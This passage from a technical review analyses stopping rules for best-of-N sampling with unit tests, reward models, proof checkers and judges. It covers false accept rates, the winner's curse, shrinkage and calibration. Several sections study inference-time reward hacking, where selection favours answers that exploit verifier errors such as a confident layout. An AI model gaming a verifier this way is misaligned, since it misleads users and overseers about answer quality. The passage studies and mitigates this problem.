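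Programs that pass the tests are more often wrong when they come from weaker models, so the ceiling a/s is lower for those models. If a weak model's ceiling is below a strong model's accuracy on a single draw, the weak model can't match the strong one with any number of draws. Several of the models had ceilings below GPT-4o's single-draw accuracy. Wrong programs passed mainly on tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct.

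To find the best limit on attempts, Stroebl and colleagues replayed 200 programs per HumanEval task in 1,000 random orders. Accepting a correct program earned 1 point, accepting a wrong one carried a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points, and finding no passing program scored 0. Although the score ignored computation, the best limit was often very low. With a penalty of 4, for example, it was five attempts or fewer. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts. The researchers attribute this to the models solving most of the easy tasks within a few attempts, which left the tasks where wrong programs were more likely to pass.

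Their paper includes its own model with two types of task, using values measured for Llama 3.1 8B. In the model, 58% of tasks are easy, and Llama solves them with probability 0.87 per attempt. The other 42% are hard, and it solves them with probability 0.13. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These values imply that 84% of programs accepted at the first attempt are correct, 58% at the second and 42% at the third. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the system should therefore stop after two attempts. If the harm is ten times as great as the benefit, the system shouldn't try at all.

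For the Code Llama and Command models, though, the share of wrong programs rose much more gradually, and the best limit was much higher when wrong programs did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. They used tests written by people. Tests written by a language model might also reject correct programs, which would lower t and could lower the ceiling further.

In a 2026 replication, Iyengar instead measured the false accept rate f, which rises with the strength of the generator. The rank correlation between f and the model's accuracy was 0.97 across 17 models on HumanEval+ and 0.95 across 10 models on MBPP+, where 1 means the two rankings are identical. Both results reuse the programs that Stroebl and colleagues released, so they confirm the pattern in the same data. For new evidence, Iyengar ran 80,403 programs from three generators on CodeContests and found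 the same ordering. These generators, from the Llama 3 and Gemma families, are also old, so neither paper shows how large the effect is for current models. A plausible explanation for this pattern is that a stronger model's mistakes are subtler and show up only on unusual inputs.

Verifiers that give a score seem to accept more of a larger generator's wrong answers mostly because the threshold stays fixed. Iyengar compared wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and the 8B version on MATH-500. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often. When Iyengar set the threshold separately for each generator, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did, about what chance would produce. The reward models had given higher scores to both the right and wrong answers of the larger model. A developer who upgrades the generator should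 therefore measure t and f again and reset the threshold. A fixed set of unit tests has no threshold to reset, so the only remedy is better tests.

### Experts recheck late acceptances

*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to collect training data, provides evidence that late acceptances are worse in mathematics. The open model Qwen3-8B wrote up to eight answers to each problem, and a verifier accepted those whose final answer matched a reference. The researchers sorted the problems by how many attempts it took to get at least one accepted and one rejected answer. Three mathematics PhDs then judged 100 accepted answers from each group without knowing which group each came from, and two language models judged 1,000 from each group.

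| Attempts needed | Wrong, according to experts | Wrong, according to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Wrong, according to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

The increase from 28% to 49% is too large to be due to chance, but with 100 answers per group, the increase from 28% to 35% could be. All three columns rise, as expected from the two-type example. The language models found far fewer errors than the experts did, so a developer who uses another model to audit accepted answers may greatly underestimate f.

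Most of the answers counted as wrong here probably reach the expected result by unsound reasoning, because every accepted answer had already matched the reference. For example, when asked for the reciprocal of the decimal part of √2, Llama worked out a decimal approximation, 2.414, and surrounded it with meaningless steps. Such failures matter to users who rely on the argument, though perhaps not to those who need only the final number. The 28% figure also overstates the error rate for early acceptances in general, because the groups leave out the easiest problems, where the first two answers both passed.

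Rao and colleagues prove a version of the pattern without sorting questions into types. They treat every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start and assume that f is the same on every problem. If only one answer passes in N attempts, the expected probability that it is wrong rises steadily with N and approaches 1, because a verifier error is a more likely explanation for a single success among thousands of attempts than a generator that is almost never right. The argument requires f to be above zero.

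### What the ROC curve determines

So far t and f have been fixed, but a developer with a scored verifier can lower both by raising the threshold. The verifier's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots t against f for every threshold. Raising the threshold moves the verifier along this curve from the top right corner, where it accepts everything, toward the bottom left, where it accepts almost nothing.

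Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *ROC-n-reroll* that, for a single question, this curve and p together determine the accuracy of both the first-accept rule and fixed best-of-N. For the first-accept rule, this is because the odds that an accepted answer is correct equal the generator's odds multiplied by t/f, the slope of a straight line from the bottom left corner to the threshold's point on the curve. If the curve is concave, meaning that it gets steadily steeper toward the bottom left, a higher score always indicates an answer that is more likely to be correct. Raising the threshold then always improves accuracy but requires more draws.

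The accuracy of best-of-N depends on the verifier's whole ROC curve. With two draws, it is p² + 2p(1 − p)A, where p is the probability that a candidate is correct and A is the area under the curve, which equals the probability that a correct candidate outscores a wrong one. The first term covers the case where both candidates are correct, and the second covers the case where only one is correct and it scores higher.

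If the curve is concave and both rules make the same average number of draws, the first-accept rule is at least as accurate as best-of-N. For example, with a perfect verifier and p = 0.2, the first-accept rule needs 5 draws on average and is always right, while best-of-5 is right 67% of the time. Best-of-5 keeps drawing after it has found a correct answer and stops after five wrong ones. The first-accept rule instead uses those unneeded draws to continue searches that haven't yet found a correct answer.

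This is consistent with the earlier example, where only answers above 0.95 were correct and best-of-9 beat the threshold rule, because the threshold rule made only 5 draws on average there. If its threshold rises from 0.80 to 0.89, it also averages 9 draws and is right 45% of the time, against 37% for best-of-9.

The advantage disappears as the budget grows. With a very high threshold, the first-accept rule returns only answers from the top of the score range. Best-of-N with a very large N does the same, because the highest of many scores is almost certain to lie there. Both accuracies therefore approach the precision of the highest-scoring answers, which is mp/(mp + 1 − p), where m is the slope of the ROC curve at its bottom left corner and p is the fraction of sampled answers that are correct. This limit is 100% if some correct answers score higher than every wrong answer.

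Results from small budgets are a poor guide to this limit, because they depend on the other end of the curve. Suppose p = 0.3 and two verifiers both give a low score to 80% of the wrong answers. The first gives all other answers the same high score. The second does too, except that it gives half of the correct answers a still higher score, which no wrong answer gets. With a threshold that excludes only the low scores, both have t = 1 and f = 0.2, so both reach 68% accuracy at 2.3 draws on average. A larger budget can't raise accuracy any further with the first verifier, but with the second, a higher threshold raises it to 100% at 6.7 draws on average. Dorner and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Even if the curve is concave and the developer knows the first-accept rule's accuracy at every budget up to some point where it is still rising, accuracy may stop improving there or go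 on to reach 100%. They prove a similar result for best-of-N.

Dorner and colleagues (ICLR 2026) tested the theory with Qwen3 and Llama models. For a few GSM8K questions, they scored 1,000 answers per question, estimated ROC curves and used them to predict the accuracy of the first-accept rule and best-of-N closely. On one question, best-of-N accuracy was almost identical for different verifiers up to three draws and then diverged. They also ran both rules on all the test questions in GSM8K and MATH-500, with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator and a limit of 25 draws for the first-accept rule. The first-accept rule was more accurate at small budgets, and best-of-N caught up at larger ones. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B were equally good verifiers at small budgets but not at larger ones. The proofs cover single questions, so these dataset-wide averages are separate evidence.

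The comparison at equal average draws favors the first-accept rule only when the system can use the draws it saves. A system that generates all N candidates at once to shorten the user's wait saves no draws, so it should usually return the highest-scoring candidate. In Iyengar's tests on SWE-Bench Verified, whenever there were two or more patches, submitting the highest-scoring one beat choosing at random among those above a threshold, for every threshold tried.

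Real curves aren't always concave either. Iyengar also tested Weaver, a score that combines many verifiers, on answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH-500, the answer with the highest Weaver score was right 86 to 93% of the time, against about 81% for answers selected by language model judges. On GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, the answer with the highest Weaver score was right only about 43% of the time, against 46 to 49% with a single call to a judge. The two methods use different verifiers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the stopping rule, but a top score was clearly much less reliable on GPQA. Where the highest scores are less reliable than middle ones, a stricter threshold or a larger N can lower accuracy.

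### Proof checkers as stopping signals

A proof checker nearly removes the ceiling. It never accepts an invalid proof unless it has a bug or an extra assumption goes unnoticed, so f is practically 0 and a/s is practically 1. The formula reduces to 1 − (1 − tp)^N, which approaches 100% as N grows for any question the generator can solve. On the harder type of question above, with p = 0.01 and t = 0.9, the system succeeds within 100 draws 60% of the time and within 500 draws 99% of the time. With f = 0.05, its success rate could never exceed 15%. The system can stop at the first accepted proof, which is equally trustworthy however many draws it took to find.

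The checker can still reject a valid proof, for example if it runs out of time. Stroebl and colleagues consider false rejections less of a problem because they usually only require extra draws. The exception is a question where the checker would reject every correct proof the generator can write, and they don't know whether this happens in practice.

The more serious risk is that the formal statement doesn't match the question. The system translates the question before it starts drawing, so a translation mistake affects every draw and more sampling can't correct it. If the 19% error rate from *The Faithfulness Gap* applied and the wrong statements were as easy to prove as the right ones, 81% of accepted proofs would answer the question asked, whether they came early or late.

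Wrong statements may well differ in difficulty, though. A translation that weakens the conclusion makes the proof easier, and one with contradictory assumptions makes it easier still, because anything follows from a contradiction. The system would then stop early on a valid proof of the wrong statement, so early acceptances would be more suspect than late ones, the reverse of the pattern with unit tests. If the translated statement is false and its assumptions don't contradict each other, no proof exists and the system uses its whole budget.

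## Why does the winning score overstate the answer's quality?

A system can accept a proof checker's result as correct, but a reward model's score is only an estimate. A candidate is more likely to win when the error in its score is in its favor, so winning scores are too high on average, even if the errors average zero over all the candidates.

The same problem occurs in auctions. When oil companies bid for a field that is worth about the same to any of them, each estimates how much oil the field holds. The highest bid tends to come from the company that overestimates the most, so the winner often pays too much, which is known as the winner's curse. An accurate bidder avoids overpaying but seldom wins. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, calculates that if ten companies bid what they believe the field is worth, one with a perfect estimate wins only about one auction in 500,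 because all nine rivals have to guess too low.

The same thing happens to one person comparing several options. James Smith and Robert Winkler of Duke University named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. In their simplest example, three projects are each worth zero, and an analyst estimates each one with an independent normal error that has a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks that project should expect it to fall short of its estimate by 0.85. This gap shrinks as the true values move further apart, because the highest estimate then tends to belong to the project that is actually best. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) revised the simulated figures behind this last result but not its direction.

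### Shrinking the score

Suppose that, on a given question, a candidate's score s is its true quality q plus an error e. The two are independent and normal. Quality has mean μ and variance σ_q², and the error has mean 0 and variance σ_e². Let ρ be the share of the score's variance that comes from quality:

ρ = σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e²)

Now consider the quantity d = (q − μ) − ρ(s − μ). Its covariance with s is σ_q² − ρ(σ_q² + σ_e²), which is zero. Jointly normal quantities with zero covariance are independent, so the score carries no information about d, and d averages zero whatever the score. Therefore

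E[q | s] = μ + ρ(s − μ)

The best estimate of a candidate's quality is its score pulled toward the mean, μ, a correction statisticians call shrinkage. The size of the correction depends on ρ, which Arbuzov calls the reliability. At ρ = 1 the score needs no correction, and at ρ = 0 every candidate gets the same estimate, μ.

If true quality and verifier error both have variance 1, the mean is 0 and the acceptance threshold is 2, about one draw in 13 reaches the threshold. The accepted candidates have an average score of 2.64, but their true quality averages 1.32 because ρ, the share of score variance that comes from true quality, is one half. Only 18% of them have a true quality of 2 or more.

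### Best-of-N and a fixed threshold behave differently

With fixed best-of-N, the overstatement grows with N. It equals σ_e√(1 − ρ) times the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, which is 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100. With a fixed threshold, the number of earlier draws makes no difference. The system has discarded those draws, and the accepted candidate is simply one that happened to score at least 2, so its expected overstatement is the same on the first draw as on the fiftieth. Only a change in the threshold changes it. In the example, half of every average winning score is overstatement:

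| Rule | Average draws | Average winning score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 | 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| Best of 100 | 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| Best of 1,000 | 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| Threshold 1 | 4.2 | 1.83 | 0.92 |
| Threshold 2 | 12.7 | 2.64 | 1.32 |
| Threshold 3 | 59 | 3.51 | 1.75 |

This holds for a single question, but across a mix of questions, late acceptances come mostly from hard ones, as with the falling precision described earlier. If quality on a hard question averages −1 instead of 0, candidates that reach a threshold of 2 have an average quality of 0.75, and their scores overstate it by 1.75 on average.

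*Who Moved the Frontier?* (Zanolini and Le, 2026) simulates the threshold case. In the simulated contest, people or AI agents submit changes to a small language model, and a noisy test accepts a change if its measured gain is large enough. The accepted changes had a total measured gain of 6,974 points but a true gain of 3,194.

In the normal model, true quality rises with N and with the threshold, but more slowly than the score, so the overstatement doesn't make the answers worse. The harm comes from acting on the inflated score, for example by drawing too many candidates or telling a user that an answer is better than it is.

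### The threshold for noisy scores

The optimal threshold without noise is the value at which one more draw is expected to gain exactly its price c. With noise, the system never observes quality, so the most it can know about a candidate is the shrunken score, v = μ + ρ(s − μ). Replacing every candidate's unknown quality with v leaves the expected payoff of any stopping rule unchanged. The search problem is therefore the same as before, with v in place of the score:

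E[max(v − τ, 0)] = c

The system stops when the best shrunken score reaches τ. *Feasible Search Behavior* (2026) states Weitzman's rule in this form for a searcher who learns only the expected reward of each opened box. The threshold then lies between the threshold for a box that reveals nothing when opened and the threshold for one that reveals its exact reward.

Shrunken scores have a standard deviation of σ_q√ρ, which is smaller than that of quality itself. Less spread means less chance that another draw will look much better than the current best, so fewer draws are worth their price. A system that ignores the noise makes the opposite mistake. Errors widen the spread of its raw scores, the extra spread looks like a chance of finding something better, and the system keeps drawing. With both variances at 1 and a price of 0.02 per draw, the results are:

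| System | Threshold on the raw score | Average draws | Average true quality | Payoff after paying for draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect scores | 1.66 | 20.8 | 2.08 | 1.66 |
| Noisy scores, uncorrected | 2.55 | 28.1 | 1.56 | 0.99 |
| Noisy scores, corrected | 2.14 | 15.4 | 1.38 | 1.07 |

The uncorrected system predicts a payoff of 2.55 but gets 0.99. The correction raises the payoff by only 0.08 here, but it helps more when the verifier is less accurate. If the error variance is 4 instead of 1, the uncorrected system makes 42 draws on average for a payoff of 0.21, while the corrected one makes about 10 for a payoff of 0.59.

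Noise can also lengthen the search. Suppose one candidate in ten is correct, and a verifier never accepts a wrong answer but rejects half of the correct ones. If each draw takes little compute, the best policy is still to keep drawing until the verifier accepts a candidate, which takes 20 draws on average instead of the 10 needed with a perfect verifier.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

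Under the normal model, a higher score always indicates a better answer on average. But real errors may be heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors aren't especially rare. In that case, an extreme score is more likely to reflect an extreme error than extreme quality, so the expected quality of the top-scoring candidates falls back toward the average.

Systematic errors can do more damage. Suppose 99% of scores are exactly right, but 1% of candidates have some feature, such as a confident layout, that adds 5 points whatever their quality. If quality has mean 0 and variance 1, a candidate that scores 3 has an expected quality of 2.45. One that scores 4 has an expected quality of −0.74, because it almost certainly received the 5-point bonus and has a true quality of −1. A candidate with the bonus appears on about one question in ten with ten draws, and on nearly every question with 300,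 where it usually wins.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) describe four ways true quality can change as N grows: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call a rise followed by a fall "reward hacking" and the N at the peak the "hacking threshold". Their main theorem is that true quality has at most one turning point, because raising N steadily moves probability toward higher-scoring candidates.

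The paper states this theorem for any bounded measure of true quality, but it doesn't hold for all of them. Suppose answers are wrong in the bottom half of scores, right from the 50th to the 99th percentile, wrong from there to the 99.99th, and right above that. Best-of-N is then right 49% of the time with one draw, 90% with ten, 6% with 500 and 99% with 50,000, so accuracy changes direction twice as N grows, which the theorem rules out. The theorem holds if average quality changes direction at most once as the score rises, which is close to the condition in *Whether or Where?*. Under that condition, reward hacking requires quality to decline among the highest-scoring candidates while small increases in N still help.

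Khalaf and colleagues use the single peak to choose N. Their method, HedgeTune, needs a sample of answers with both verifier scores and true quality, which could come from a stronger judge that is too expensive to run on every candidate. It converts the scores to percentiles u between 0 and 1, estimates the average quality g(u) at each percentile, and solves for the N at which

∫ g(u)(1 + N ln u)u^(N−1) du = 0

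The factor 1 + N ln u is negative for percentiles below e^(−1/N) and positive above. At N = 10 the boundary is about the 90th percentile. Raising N slightly shifts probability from answers below the boundary to answers above it, and the solution to the equation is the N at which this shift stops improving quality.

HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-N, which draws N candidates and picks one at random, favoring those with higher scores. A temperature setting controls how strongly it favors them. In a controlled test, the researchers took 60,000 summaries of one text, all written by the small open model Pythia-1.4B, and reversed the relation between score and quality for the top 5%. With about 50 or more draws, soft best-of-N with a tuned temperature gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N.

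A more realistic test used 800 instructions with 12,600 answers each, again from a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. A larger reward model supplied the "true" quality, and the verifiers were 44-million-parameter models trained on its preferences, with a quarter of the labels corrupted in some runs. When quality rose and then fell, HedgeTune found settings near the peak. When a verifier's scores were consistently opposed to true quality, the best setting was to ignore them and pick an answer at random. The models are very small by current standards, and agreement between two reward models doesn't show that an answer is correct. HedgeTune also sets N before any answers are drawn, so it can't adjust N to the scores on a particular question. A developer with enough labeled answers could get much the same result by trying several values of N and keeping the best.

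### Tail competition

On questions with right and wrong answers, best-of-N succeeds only if the highest-scoring correct candidate beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, an October 2026 paper, work out who wins this competition as N grows. Suppose both groups have normal scores, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w for correct and wrong answers. With two draws, the group with the higher mean has the advantage. With very many draws, the group with the wider spread does, because its best score keeps rising faster. If correct answers have the higher mean and wrong answers the wider spread, accuracy rises and then falls. The highest wrong score catches up at roughly

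n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

Yano and colleagues scored GSM8K answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct with several reward models. With Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, correct answers averaged 6.4 with a variance of 2.2, and wrong answers averaged 2.5 with a variance of 7.5, which gives an n* of about 125 draws. With another reward model, RAMO, n* is about 22. Both estimates are rough because score distributions vary from problem to problem.

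A system doesn't know which candidates are correct, so the researchers' early-stopping test estimates the two groups from the scores alone:

1. Draw at least 32 candidates.
2. Fit a mixture of two normal distributions to their scores, and treat the one with the higher mean as the correct answers.
3. If the lower group has the wider spread, calculate n* from the fitted values.
4. Stop if the number of draws has reached n*, and return the highest-scoring candidate. Otherwise draw again, up to the planned budget.

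The test relies on correct answers having the higher mean. If the mixture separates the two groups cleanly, there are four possibilities:

| Higher mean score | Wider spread | Accuracy as N grows | Effect of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Correct answers | Rises | Doesn't stop the search |
| Correct answers | Wrong answers | Rises, then falls | Can stop before the fall |
| Wrong answers | Correct answers | Falls, then rises | Stops before the recovery, which does harm |
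| Wrong answers | Wrong answers | Falls | Doesn't stop the search, though stopping would help |

In the paper's data, 71% of cases met the conditions for a rise and fall, and 1.4% met those for a harmful stop. Allowing a stop only when the means are at least one point apart would reduce these shares to 57% and 0.4%.

The 71% probably overstates the danger. Variance reflects both unusually low and unusually high scores, but only high scores can win. For all six reward models, the scores of wrong GSM8K answers had a longer tail on the low side, so part of their extra spread is harmless. Accuracy averaged over all problems was still rising at 8,192 draws for each of the four reward models with full results.

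Those results cover 2,878 problem-generator pairs in mathematics, formal proofs and programming, mostly with older models. With the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model and a budget of 8,192 draws, the test saved 28% of the draws and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 39.4%. With a budget of 1,024, it saved 24% but lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. On the problems the researchers classed as reward hacking, it raised accuracy at 8,192 draws from 4.9% to 8.6%. But plain best-of-32 was right on 15.7% of those problems, so the test often stopped too late or not at all.

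Yano and colleagues also compared their test with the upper-confidence-bound rules of Kalayci and colleagues. At an average of 32 draws, the older rules did as well or slightly better. At 1,024 draws, the new test reached 33.9% and the best older rule reached 32.2%. The older rules stop when another draw is unlikely to raise the score enough, so they cannot detect when higher scores have started to indicate worse answers.

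### Shrinkage and fresh scores

Shrinkage takes almost no computation. On a single question with constant ρ, it never changes which candidate ranks first, so a system can use it to decide to stop sooner or to distrust the winner, but not to pick a better one. It also depends on estimates of μ and ρ. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), who work on online experiments at Meta, warn in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that results can be sensitive to the assumed distribution of true values, arguably even more so after selection. In simulated experiments, *Valuing Winners* (2026) found that corrections helped most when the options were nearly tied and the noise was large. When one option was clearly ahead, the overstatement was small, and correcting it often added more error than it removed.

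A second option is to score the winner again. If the new error is independent and averages zero, the new score is right on average, because it played no part in the selection. In the example with threshold 2, the accepted candidates' first scores average 2.64 and their second scores average 1.32. This takes one extra verification per question. But if the system keeps drawing until some candidate passes both checks, it also selects on the second score, and part of the overstatement returns.

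Zanolini and Le found a similar effect in their contest. A contestant who submitted 100 copies of the current best model earned an average of $16,707 for no improvement when the contest based payment on the test runs that had led to acceptance. With fresh runs, the contestant still earned $6,172, because the rule paid for lucky results without charging for unlucky ones.

Scoring an answer again doesn't help if the verifier makes the same mistake. A second reward model may share the first one's errors even if it was trained on separate data. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show this problem in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*. They simulated assigning refugees to cities under conditions where no assignment could raise employment, yet the standard evaluation method, which relies on a predictive model, reported gains of about 60%. They also prove that large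 false gains can remain when one model chooses the assignments and another, trained on separate data, evaluates them.

Adding judges has the same limit. Arbuzov calculates that if the biases of twelve judges have a correlation of 0.9, averaging their scores reduces bias only about as well as 1.1 independent judges would, but reduces random noise to 29% of one judge's. The average therefore looks precise but keeps nearly all the shared bias. If a different kind of check is used, such as running the program on new inputs, its errors are more likely to be independent of the judges' errors.

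### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) try to identify candidates with unreliable scores. They reason that a reward model is most accurate on answers like those in its training data, and that a large N produces unusual answers that the model scores inaccurately. Their "caution" method trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. The network predicts poorly on unfamiliar answers, so its error measures how unfamiliar an answer is. The system subtracts a multiple of this error from each candidate's score and returns the candidate with the highest adjusted score.

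In one example, the question is how much more laundry one person does than another. A wrong answer, laid out in four numbered steps, halved the wrong quantity and got 50 pounds instead of 100. The reward model ranked it near the top of 1,000 candidates, and the penalty moved it down to 996th.

They tested the method on answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with N up to 512. The prediction network saw only GSM8K questions in training. MATH-500 is harder mathematics, and BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of varied reasoning tasks. Each cell gives the best accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512:

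| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

The combination greatly reduced the decline on GSM8K, though accuracy still fell by 1.5 points from its peak. On the other two benchmarks, the penalty alone did better than the combination, so adding the reward model's scores made the results worse. A developer who uses only the reward model on such tasks would do better with far fewer draws.

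Some of the gain may come from formatting. The wrong laundry answer ignored the required format, and Yu and colleagues report that the penalty favors answers that follow it. If so, a simple format check might produce part of the same gain. The prediction network also has to be weak enough to fail on unfamiliar answers. Larger versions predicted the reward model's representations more accurately but picked correct answers slightly less often.

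The penalty could also reject a correct solution because it is unusual. This would matter most on hard questions, where a large N is useful because it finds rare solutions. The experiments fixed N in advance, so they don't show whether a threshold on the penalized score would make a good stopping rule.

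## Does a well-calibrated verifier prevent confident stops on wrong answers?

A verifier is calibrated if answers it scores 0.9 are right 90% of the time. If this holds on each question separately, a system that stops once an answer scores at least 0.9 will be right at least 90% of the time. The system may be right less often if the verifier is calibrated only on average over many questions, which is what developers usually measure.

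### One question at a time

Suppose that on a given question a candidate with score v is correct with probability v. A first-accept rule with threshold τ returns a random draw from the candidates that score τ or more. Its chance of being correct is the average of those candidates' scores, which is at least τ. Earlier rejections don't change this chance, and if scores are calibrated this way on every question, precision is at least τ for any mix of questions. Picking the highest-scoring of many candidates doesn't make its score too high either, because the other scores carry no information about whether it is correct. A score calibrated this way already includes the shrinkage described earlier.

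Even with a well-calibrated verifier, up to one in ten stops at a threshold of 0.9 will be wrong. Calibration is also demanding, because the score has to reflect both how often the generator solves the question and how good the answer looks. If the generator never solves a question, every candidate must score zero, however plausible it is.

Calibration averaged over questions is much easier to achieve. Take the equal mix of two question types from earlier, with ceilings of 67% and 15%, and draw 2,000 candidates for each type:

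| | Easier questions | Harder questions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted candidates | 270 | 117 | 387 |
| Accepted and correct | 180 | 18 | 198 |
| Precision | 67% | 15% | 51% |

A verifier that scores every accepted candidate 0.51 and every rejected one 0.006 is perfectly calibrated on this pool. But a system that keeps drawing candidates for each question until it accepts one is right only 41% of the time, the unweighted average of 67% and 15%.

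The difference comes from how much each question counts. In the pool, a question counts once for every accepted candidate, so the harder questions supply only 30% of the acceptances. A system that stops at the first acceptance returns one answer per question, so the harder questions supply half of the returned answers. In general, the pooled figure exceeds the precision of the stops by the covariance between a question's acceptance rate and its precision, divided by the average acceptance rate. The covariance is positive here because questions with more correct candidates have both higher acceptance rates and higher precision. If a verifier accepted most often on the questions where it was least reliable, the covariance would be negative and the pooled figure would be too low.

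A larger budget widens the gap. In this example, accepted answers are right 51% of the time with a limit of one draw, 48% with a limit of 10, and 42% with a limit of 40. A verifier can therefore pass a calibration check on single answers, yet its accepted answers can become less accurate when the system may draw repeatedly. Running the stopping rule itself on labeled questions, and counting one stop per question, measures the accuracy of those accepted answers.

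If the verifier were calibrated on each question, it would score accepted candidates 0.67 on the easier questions and 0.15 on the harder ones. A threshold of 0.5 would then give 67% precision, but much of the protection against wrong answers would come from never answering the harder questions.

Pooling also overstates how well a verifier tells right answers from wrong ones, as measured by the area under its ROC curve (AUC). For a language model scoring software patches on SWE-Bench Verified, Iyengar found an AUC of 0.79 over all issues together but 0.75 within a single issue. An issue's average score correlated at 0.59 with how often the agent solved it, so part of the pooled AUC came from recognizing easy issues, which doesn't help a system choose between two patches for the same issue. *UNISCALE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a pooled AUC of 0.81 for 105,840 answers to 210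 questions, produced with 168 combinations of model and search settings. The AUC within a question could well be lower there too.

### The scores that trigger a stop

A first-accept rule only needs reliable scores at or above its threshold, because it rejects every candidate below the threshold, whatever its exact score. If the threshold is above 0.3 and the verifier gives 0.3 to candidates that are right 10% of the time, the system draws again, as it would if the score were an accurate 0.1.

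Expected calibration error (ECE), the standard summary of calibration, can be low even when many stops are wrong. It groups candidates by score, takes the gap between average score and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. Suppose 95% of candidates score below the stopping threshold and their scores match their accuracy exactly, while the other 5% score 0.9, above the threshold, but are right only half the time. The ECE is 0.05 × 0.4, or 0.02, which looks excellent, but half of the stops are wrong.

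The reverse can happen too. *RubricRefine* (LeVine, Evers and colleagues, 2026) found this with agents that complete a task by writing a program that calls several software tools. A language model reads the task and the tools' documentation, writes a checklist, and scores each draft program against it from 1 to 10. The generator then revises the draft. The loop ends at a score of 10, after two rounds without improvement, or after five rounds. The system then runs the best-scoring program once. On M3ToolEval, a benchmark of such tasks, this raised average success across seven models from 62% for a single unchecked attempt to 86%.

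Dividing the scores by 10 turns them into stated probabilities. Their ECE was 0.106 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.165 for Gemma-4-26B, a small open model whose middle scores were unreliable. But of the 329 programs that Gemma scored 10, 87% worked. A run ends at its first 10, so each run adds at most one program to this group, and 87% is also the share of these stops that were correct. Gemma was still overconfident, since a score of 10 is a stated probability of 100%.

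The 87% applies only to programs from the revision loop. When Gemma scored independent first drafts, its AUC fell from 0.795 to 0.700. Using the checklist to pick the best of five independent drafts gave 50% success, slightly below the 53% from picking without a checklist, whereas revision reached 85%. Revision produces more working programs, which by itself makes a score of 10 more trustworthy. But AUC doesn't depend on the share of working programs, so its fall indicates that Gemma was also worse at judging the first drafts. A threshold that a developer has checked on revised answers may not be safe for independent ones.

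The scores also depend on the documentation. LeVine and colleagues replaced every parameter name in it with a wrong, generic one and tested GPT-4o. A single attempt succeeded 60% of the time, while the checklist method succeeded 42% of the time. The checklist method did worse because its checklist required the wrong names, and the loop rewrote correct calls to use them. When the documentation was only cut short, the method kept its advantage of about 20 points. If the documentation is wrong, a score of 10 shows only that the program matches the documentation, much as a proof checker can accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

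### When asking again helps

A developer who distrusts a score can call the verifier several times on the same candidate and take the majority verdict. This removes random errors but reinforces consistent ones. Iyengar models this by giving each candidate its own probability q that a single call accepts it. If every q is 0 or 1, as with a judge that never changes its verdict, extra calls change nothing. Otherwise, a majority of many calls accepts nearly all candidates with q above one half, including wrong answers, and rejects nearly all those below, including correct ones.

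Let T_k and F_k be the true and false accept rates for a majority of k calls. The precision ceiling depends on the ratio of the false rate to the true rate, so k calls lower it, compared with one call, exactly when

F_k / F_1 > T_k / T_1

A rise in false acceptances does not necessarily lower the ceiling, because voting can also raise the true accept rate. In Iyengar's example, 40% of candidates are correct. Of the wrong ones, 60% have a q of 0.75 and the rest have a q of 0.05, so a single call accepts 47% of wrong answers and a majority vote over very many calls accepts 60%. If the judge always accepts 90% of the correct answers and never accepts the other 10%, voting lowers the ceiling from 56% to 50%. If every correct answer instead has a q of 0.6, voting raises the true accept rate from 60% to 100% and the ceiling from 46% to 53%.

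With the same numbers, a second verifier call at the moment of stopping gives less protection than it seems to. It accepts 72% of the wrong answers that passed the first call, compared with 47% of wrong answers in general, because 96% of those that passed belong to the deceptive group.

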